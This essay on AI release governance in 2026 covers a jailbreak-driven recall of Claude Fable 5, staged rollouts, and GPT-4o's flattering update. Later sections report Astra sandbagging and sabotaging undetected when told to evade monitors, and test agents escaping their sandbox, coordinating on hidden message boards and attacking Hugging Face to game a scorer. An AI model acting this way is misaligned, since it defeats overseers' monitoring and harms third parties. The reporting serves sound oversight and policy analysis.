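On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to customers worldwide. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the American government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

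Within three days, researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, had found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the Treasury secretary. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), a timeline compiled from several outlets, reports that the White House then asked the NSA to check the finding and that the NSA confirmed the safeguards could be removed.

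At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the White House told Anthropic to disable both models within roughly 90 minutes. A formal directive from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology foreigners may obtain, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

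| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | Chosen Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks examining Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

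The classifier added in the repair also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become worse and that it also blocked basic questions about biology. In effect, Anthropic accepted many small false alarms to lower the chance of missing a real attack.

### Whether the recall was justified

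Officials describe the recall as a necessary check on a company that would not listen. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". Multiple sources said the government had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new executive order. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, claimed that Amodei had played down the problem and refused to fix it.

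A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. The source said the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can be willing to repair a safeguard but not to take its main product offline during the repair.

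The dispute is largely about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic says it did not. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all of them could do it. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, which would be far more serious.

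Anthropic's claim is the more specific of the two, and other researchers could check it if they had Amazon's report. But Anthropic has an enormous amount to lose. The government has not published the NSA's findings, so outsiders can't evaluate them. The outcome seems to fit Anthropic's account better, since a classifier aimed at one technique was enough to get the controls lifted. It would have been strange for officials to accept such a narrow repair if the model's full abilities had really been open to anyone. Still, they might have accepted it to end an embarrassing dispute.

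Even if the government was right to worry on 12 June, export controls were a poor tool. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a directive against foreigners would still have left American criminals free to use the bypass. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted partners who were using it to defend software, although the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards. Even the American partners waited two weeks to get it back.

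The history between the two sides makes it more plausible that officials acted arbitrarily in June. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March a judge found that the record supported an inference of illegal retaliation, although an appeals court sided with the military in April. This history doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith in June, but the letter gave no specific reasons, so it did little to reassure anyone who suspected they had.

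The case is also evidence against relying on gates alone. Thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it by the same government, missed a weakness that a partner found within three days. Because the partner was a skilled research team looking for weaknesses, the finding supports having experts keep attacking a model after launch more than it supports waiting to see what customers do.

Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four questions:

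- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else learn the technique?

A scale like this would have given both sides a more useful subject to discuss on 12 June than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously enough. They disagreed on the first question, which testers could have answered within days by trying the same tasks on other models. Because the scale would be used to judge the same companies that write it, a government should decide for itself what score would lead it to act.

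### Auditors who read the risk report

Government testers mostly examine a model, while an auditor can also examine the developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic already aims to have outsiders review its risk reports. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of legislative proposals, describes what a compulsory version of this review would involve.

The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models, and question the company. She would then publish a review of whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether she agreed with the overall level of risk. She would have to protect confidential information, but the developer could not otherwise stop her from publishing her concerns, including any about how it had treated her.

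Anthropic proposes that developers issue these reports at least every six months. A developer may release several models in that time, so an audit of the report is not a gate for each release. It is better suited to checking assumptions that many releases share. For example, if a company argues that its monitoring would detect a model sabotaging the company's research, one good audit of the monitoring is useful for every model that depends on it.

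A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose each auditor would independently miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. If the developer can consult three in private and publish only the most favourable opinion, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 65.7%. This is the same as under the earlier rule that lets any one of three reviewers approve a release, but here the public sees only one auditor and assumes the chance is 30%.

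To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that a government agency rate auditors and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. It also suggests a common fund, so that no auditor depends on one developer for income. These are sensible ideas, but Anthropic admits that the field of independent evaluation is still immature. Random assignment can't do very much when there are only a few qualified organisations and many of their staff know people at the companies.

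In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model as it changes, which would avoid testing one checkpoint while the developer releases another. She could also hear objections that never reach the formal file, the kind of information that the senior officials who decided to launch Challenger lacked.

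Someone embedded at a developer works with its staff every day and may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. She will also learn so many trade secrets that a broad confidentiality agreement could stop her from saying anything useful. Employee-level access doesn't let her veto a release, so the developer should agree beforehand that she can report an unresolved objection to someone outside the company before the model is released.

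### What the law can require

American states have mostly passed laws that require disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws that Anthropic supported. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. This helps outsiders notice a bad decision, but doesn't by itself stop a release.

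The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, but developers don't need its approval before they launch.

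An American president could not create a mandatory gate by executive order alone. Just Security argues that the administration would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would otherwise quickly block the attempt. CAISI has no permanent basis in law. This lack of legal authority helps explain why officials used export controls against Anthropic. Those powers already existed, though they fitted the problem badly.

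On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. It could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because outsiders can't judge how demanding an audit was if the auditors report only to the company.

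### A power to block and its critics

Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. He wants frontier models to undergo technical testing, as aircraft do, and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of the private option.

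Aviation is a somewhat imperfect model for AI regulation, because the FAA, the regulator Amodei has in mind, had the power to block the 737 MAX and still certified it. An AI regulator with the same powers and no experts of its own could make the same mistake.

Anthropic's framework sets more detailed limits on this power. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

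The agency could impose fines, ban new releases and, in extreme cases, limit models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to sue instead of acting alone, and it might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. Developers with equally capable models would be treated equally and have quick access to a judge.

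With all these limits in place, the government could not have recalled Fable based on a phone call from Amazon. It would have needed an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, or some other listed violation, and then a court's approval. This process would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary order, but it might be too slow in an emergency. The framework therefore allows provisional measures against an imminent catastrophe, but they lapse if a court doesn't uphold them in time.

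Critics doubt that any such limits would last. The James Madison Institute argues that a power over releases, however well designed, will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Fable recall is good evidence for this worry. The institute prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before launch, which needs no new law. But voluntary testing only covers developers that agree to it, and Anthropic, which calls for compulsory testing, declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

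Another danger is regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the possibility that only a few companies' models would get through. (Its publisher discloses that Andrew, one of its contributors, sits on Amazon's board.) According to Nolan (2026), smaller American developers already complain that the secret federal framework may give the leading companies a head start. Anthropic's size thresholds would spare most small companies the cost of compliance, but they don't prevent large companies from writing the tests, which those companies are now offering to help write.

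Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written too early may miss the main risks. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025, but he thinks the risks are now clear enough to test for. His claim is convincing for cyberattacks, where testers can count the systems a model breaks into, but less so for loss of control, because models increasingly recognise tests and nobody knows how to correct for that. A regulator that uses loss-of-control tests to decide which releases to block will make many mistakes, both blocking safe models and allowing dangerous ones.

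*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the June order already includes the part a mandatory system would need most, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The missing parts are mostly procedural. A company should know beforehand what result would block its model, how long the review can take and who decides. It should also get written reasons and be able to appeal.

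Any order to withdraw a model should also expire quickly unless the government renews it with new evidence. Let q be the chance that a reported weakness gives attackers something they didn't already have, h the daily harm if it does, and c the loss from a day without the model. Keeping the model offline for another day is worthwhile if q × h is more than c. On the first afternoon, before anyone has checked the report, q might be 0.5, so h would only have to be more than twice c. If testers then find that older models can do the same things, q might fall to 0.02, and h would have to be more than 50 times c. So a government could have been right to suspend Fable on 12 June but wrong to keep it offline until the end of the month.

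## Releasing in stages and withdrawing a model

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer because it couldn't tell which ones the government's order covered. A developer that has planned its rollout well can often make a smaller correction, such as disabling one feature or moving some users back to the previous model. The plan should state who gets the model first, what it can't do yet, what staff will watch for, and which results would lead the developer to widen, pause or reverse the release. It should also name the older version that will replace the model if something goes wrong.

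### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to all of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

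The problem began in training, when OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to write more of the high-scoring kind. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI ran several kinds of check before the launch:

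| Check | What OpenAI learned | Why the flattery got through |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour | No test in the release process measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the update | They dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery |
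| Trial with a few users | People seemed to like the new version | It measured ratings, preferences and usage |

OpenAI had to choose between the user trial's results and the experts' unease, and it went with the trial. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result, because people often give flattery a thumbs-up and OpenAI had partly trained the update on thumbs-up ratings. Adding users would have repeated this bias, much as adding a reviewer who reads the same file can repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

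Instead of launching the update or shelving it, OpenAI could have measured what made the testers uneasy, for instance by giving both versions messages from people who describe an obviously bad plan. If the old version endorsed 10% of these plans and the new one 20%, a test with about 200 conversations per version would detect the difference four times out of five. Someone would have had to suspect flattery first, but OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the release process.

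The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the restored version as one from November 2024, so users may also have lost some unrelated improvements.

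OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback and doesn't mention the testers' doubts. The second mentions them and says OpenAI now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain even subtle updates publicly.

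The new rule is an improvement because it gives the testers' judgement a formal effect. But it doesn't specify how much unease is enough, so a team under pressure can always decide that a vague complaint falls short. A more precise rule might be that if two testers independently report the same concern, nobody can launch the update until someone has built a test for that concern. That would delay a good update by a few days at most.

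The episode also shows that the light route for small changes needs a check of general behaviour. An update can pass tests of dangerous abilities and refusals and still make a model worse for millions of people.

### Writing the rollout plan

The first users should be people who can reveal the hazards that worry the developer. A random 1% of customers will use a model much as the other 99% will, so they are good for finding common faults. Volunteers give more detailed feedback, but they tend to be enthusiasts. Hired attackers are better than either group at finding ways around safeguards, but they can't show how often ordinary people have problems.

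Developers can also hold back features such as fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain a model, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can't easily stop customers from building their own scaffolding, but it can keep its best version private for a while and limit how many requests each account sends. Switching a feature on later should count as a new stage, since a month of good results without the feature is weak evidence of how the model will behave once it is on.

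Staff should compare the new model with the old one over the same days, using similar groups of users. Otherwise they might mistake the effects of a busy news week for a change in the model. They also shouldn't use the ratings that went into training to judge whether the training worked. It's better to have people read a random sample of conversations, count confirmed complaints, and ask some users a few weeks later whether the advice turned out well.

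The plan should state numerically what results would justify wider access. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that severe failures occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. By the rule of three, it must check about 30,000 conversations without finding any. If it finds one failure, it needs to check about 47,000 in total for the same confidence, and if it finds two, about 63,000. But extending the trial after a bad result makes it easier to pass by luck. If the true failure rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of passing is 5% with a single check and about 9% with both extensions. The plan should therefore set a limit on extensions before the trial starts.

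For a new general-purpose model without unusually dangerous abilities, the plan might look like this. If a result falls between the last two columns, access stays the same.

| Users | What stays off | Widen access if | Go back a stage if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and hired attackers | Access to outside systems | A week passes with no unresolved severe finding | Monitoring fails, or the model acts outside its permissions |
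| 1% of customers, at random | Fine-tuning and unattended tool use | Severe failures stay below the limit, and behaviour is no worse than the old model's | Staff confirm a severe failure that they can't quickly contain |
| 10% of customers | Fine-tuning | The same limits hold with tools on, and staff have rehearsed a rollback | The same, or complaints run at twice the old model's rate |
| All customers | Nothing | Not applicable | The same |

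Rolling back a model should require much less evidence than advancing it to the next release stage. If the alarm was false, users lose a few days with a slightly better model. The person on duty should therefore be able to order a rollback without asking the person responsible for the launch.

Small stages limit the damage even when staff are slow to notice it. OpenAI needed about two days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o and another to reverse it, so the flattering version was in general use for roughly three days. If OpenAI had stopped the rollout at 5% of users, it would have received less feedback and might have taken eight days instead of two to recognise the problem. Even with another day to reverse it, nine days at 5% would have meant 85% less exposure than three days at full scale.

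To keep an older version ready, a developer has to save it and have enough computers available to serve everyone at short notice. The old version also has to work with the tools and saved conversations that people have used since it was replaced. If attackers have found a new jailbreak in the meantime, restoring the old version could bring back the weakness, so staff should keep repairing its safeguards after they replace it. They also need a way to stop long tasks that the withdrawn model has already started. A developer that has never tried any of this should allow extra time for it.

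### Letting defenders go first

A random sample of customers is a bad choice of first users when a model would be useful as a weapon. Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It was also the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours.

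On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It still published a full system card, which is 244 pages long according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. This was useful because if a developer writes system cards only for general releases, outsiders will know least about the models it considers most dangerous.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes who got the model instead. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security, because open-source projects often have few paid staff. Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders a head start.

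The partners' version had few automatic barriers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers sorted suspicious use into three kinds:

- prohibited use, such as writing computer worms
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which defenders sometimes need to do
- ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities

The classifiers alerted Anthropic but blocked nothing, because blocking would have interfered with the defensive work. For general releases, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

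This arrangement relies on the choice of users to prevent misuse, whereas a general release would rely on filters. It works well as long as every partner is honest and keeps its accounts secure. Anyone who stole a partner's login would have had access to a model that refused fewer requests, and only Anthropic's staff could have stopped them. As with any group of trusted partners, the partners' good conduct is weak evidence of how well a public version would resist criminals.

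Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company judged that catastrophic risk from the model remained low, and it stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not come from the policy. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it gave up sales that its own rules would have allowed. It also means that outsiders could not have held the company to a restriction if it had decided against one.

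In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported giving the software industry time to prepare. He quotes Anthropic's announcement, in which the company predicted that abilities like Mythos's would soon spread. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

### GPT-6 Astra and withheld functions

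For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI limited what people could do with the model more than who could have it. The release took less than four weeks from the first warning:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
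| 3 September | Gave access to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days |

The evidence for the Critical designation came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how they gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

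An outside test by the security company Irregular was less alarming. Astra reportedly solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra was still below Critical. It chose the more cautious reading, which is more believable because it created more work for the company.

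The first stage of the release, with selected organisations only, was to last days, which is long enough to find technical faults but too short to learn much about misuse. The restrictions on Astra's functions mattered more. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for weaknesses, but not to create exploits. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions from its first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more requests.

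The restrictions depend on Astra refusing the right requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

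The comparison may also slightly overstate Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacking programs wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat those earlier models, so we would expect them to do worse. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes the result more convincing than a test on familiar attacks. The fixed tests cover only the model's own refusals, while in real use an attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers and account checks.

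OpenAI also added a monitor to all external use in which Astra operates tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports the company's warning that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses. False holds still occur in a release like this, but they affect individual requests rather than the whole model, and the developer can at least count them and adjust the filter.

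Anthropic's method for Mythos Preview fails if a trusted user is dishonest or careless, while OpenAI's fails if someone finds a jailbreak. A jailbreak is probably worse, because a good one can spread to every account within hours, while a stolen login affects only one partner until somebody notices. However, a small company that wants its code checked could use Astra in September but could not have used Mythos Preview in April.

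The documents changed after release as well. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health results from a misconfigured test. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A developer should tell its reviewers about corrections like these, since the reviewers approved the release based on the earlier text. The agents are a new use of the model, so weeks of ordinary chat would be weak evidence of how they behave.

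### How long a head start should last

Neither company published a formula for how long defenders should have a model to themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply one using game theory, with a lab, a defender and an attacker as the players. The lab moves first by choosing how many weeks the defender alone will have the new model. It can choose zero, which is a public release, or withhold the model from both sides. The defender and attacker then compete over a few software flaws, and the lab picks the window that leads to the best result.

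The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use it every week against anyone still unprotected. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to find the flaw it repairs and attack people who haven't installed it.

Each step has a certain chance of succeeding in a given week, and the chance depends on the AI model that the player is using. If a step succeeds with probability κ per week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The average time for a whole chain of steps is the sum of these. For Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit. An attacker with this model therefore needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or seven weeks. The same calculation for the other models in the paper, with one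 week for the defender to ship a finished patch, gives these averages for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Both have o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

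Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker gains more because the defender has more steps to complete. The last row shows why a head start helps. With an older model, the attacker is slower than the defender again. (Landolt and colleagues describe the attacker as finishing first in general, but by their own estimates this is true only of the three newest models.)

The full game produces the same pattern. If both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely change. When the two sides compete over two flaws, the lab does best by giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else, which lowers the frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The paper measures losses in units of one week's attacks on unpatched software. The head start reduces losses by about 3.5 units, while the paper assumes a loss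 of 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 for 24 weeks.

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results and other published evidence while playing five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. To allow for uncertainty, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of chances for each of four transitions from one model to the next, based on how much the five experts' estimates differed. Giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

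That range shows only that the conclusion holds despite differences among five versions of the same model, which may share the same mistakes, and it isn't the probability that the policy is right. It also doesn't reflect uncertainty about the game's simplifying assumptions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker cares only about doing damage, and there is one defender rather than thousands of organisations with different skills. The lab also counts the defender's losses as its own but, as Landolt and colleagues point out, a real company's private costs could lead it to choose a shorter window than society would want.

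The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker stays a generation behind, which requires that no one steals the model during the window and no other company releases a similar one. OpenAI released Astra 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 19 days before the 24-week window would have ended. Astra's strongest cyber functions were restricted, so the head start did not disappear entirely. The longer the planned window, the more likely a competitor is to end it early.

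The general argument is more convincing than the 24-week figure. It fits the one real case the paper discusses, in which Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Help with patching may be the most useful kind, because in the game the defender's results depend most on how quickly it can write and test patches, and attacks derived from a patch disappear if users install it within about two weeks. A developer that gives defenders early access could therefore decide when to widen it based on how many users have installed the repairs, as well as how many flaws the defenders have found.

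### When a model is only slightly better

Staging takes time and attention, and for many models it may achieve very little. If a new model can do only slightly more than existing ones, a criminal gains almost nothing from getting it a few weeks sooner. A developer that has tested the model well, left a margin for error, built strong safeguards and watches for misuse has already done most of what staging would do. On this view, staged release mainly protects against poor work elsewhere, and developers should save it for large jumps in ability or for models near a dangerous threshold.

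*The Oracle's Gambit* partly supports this. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was the smallest that Landolt and colleagues examined. A head start prevented only 14% of attacks for that step, compared with 41% for the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini. In a fifth of the draws for the smaller step, defender-first access was not the best policy.

Mythos Preview and Astra were clearly not small steps, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It also covers only what criminals can do with a model, and a model can change in other ways. The GPT-4o update was not a jump in dangerous ability, and testing its hacking or biology abilities would have given no reason to stage it. It needed a slower rollout with better questions. For a small step in ability, it seems reasonable to drop the special access programmes but keep the 1% trial, which takes little effort and catches faults unrelated to crime.

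Small changes from one model to the next can add up, as they can on the light route, so a developer should compare each model with the last one that went through a full staged release.

### Harms that staging misses

Staff who check 30,000 conversations will rarely find a fault that appears once in a million. Harms that develop slowly are also hard to detect. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and many people now use it for deeply personal advice. Someone who comes to rely on a flattering model for every decision may rate each conversation highly for months. Staff could discover this reliance only by following the same users for a long time, and most developers will have replaced the model before the results arrive.

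Users can also hide what they are doing. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI considers a user who splits an attack into steps that each look permissible and spreads them over several sessions, accounts and products. A developer can look for links between accounts, but an attacker could behave well through the early stages and wait for the limits to loosen.

Another growing weakness of monitored release is that a model could conceal its own behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. These results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor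 to break safety restrictions overall. Still, a month of monitoring that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would have been for the older model.

Even a perfect rollback doesn't recover what people have already taken from the model, such as a working exploit or answers that other developers have used to train their own models.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used or roll back the release. It can stage the release only by publishing weaker models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

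## Reviewing models during training and internal use

A rollout plan starts with a finished model, but a model can do harm before its developer has decided whether to release it. In 2026, models from four leading developers broke into other organisations' computers while the developers or their contractors were testing them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

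| Developer | Disclosed | What happened during testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations |
| Meta | 5 August | A misconfigured test let a Muse model reach the internet, and it broke into another company |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies in May, which Google disclosed after the Wall Street Journal asked |

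A release gate can't prevent incidents like these, because they happened during the kind of testing that produces the evidence reviewed at the gate. Without better containment, longer testing creates more opportunities for a break-in. Spot checks would probably miss such break-ins. If each of the three that Anthropic found took place in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them.

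### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of these cases. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous tasks looks less capable than it is. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

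The agents found ways around both restrictions, and OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
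| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff found that someone had gained control of it | Took the service offline and closed the known security holes |
| 7 July | None | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Traced it to the agents, began stopping the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

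Resuming on 7 July looks like the worst of these decisions. The staff who handled the June alert had already linked the activity to a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They closed the holes they had found, and the agents found others within about a day. Like the senior NASA managers before the Challenger launch, they went ahead without information that people below them had. A restart after an incident therefore needs its own review, in which someone must explain why the models behaved as they did and show that the repair works.

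OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They mostly seem to have attacked to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack didn't help them.

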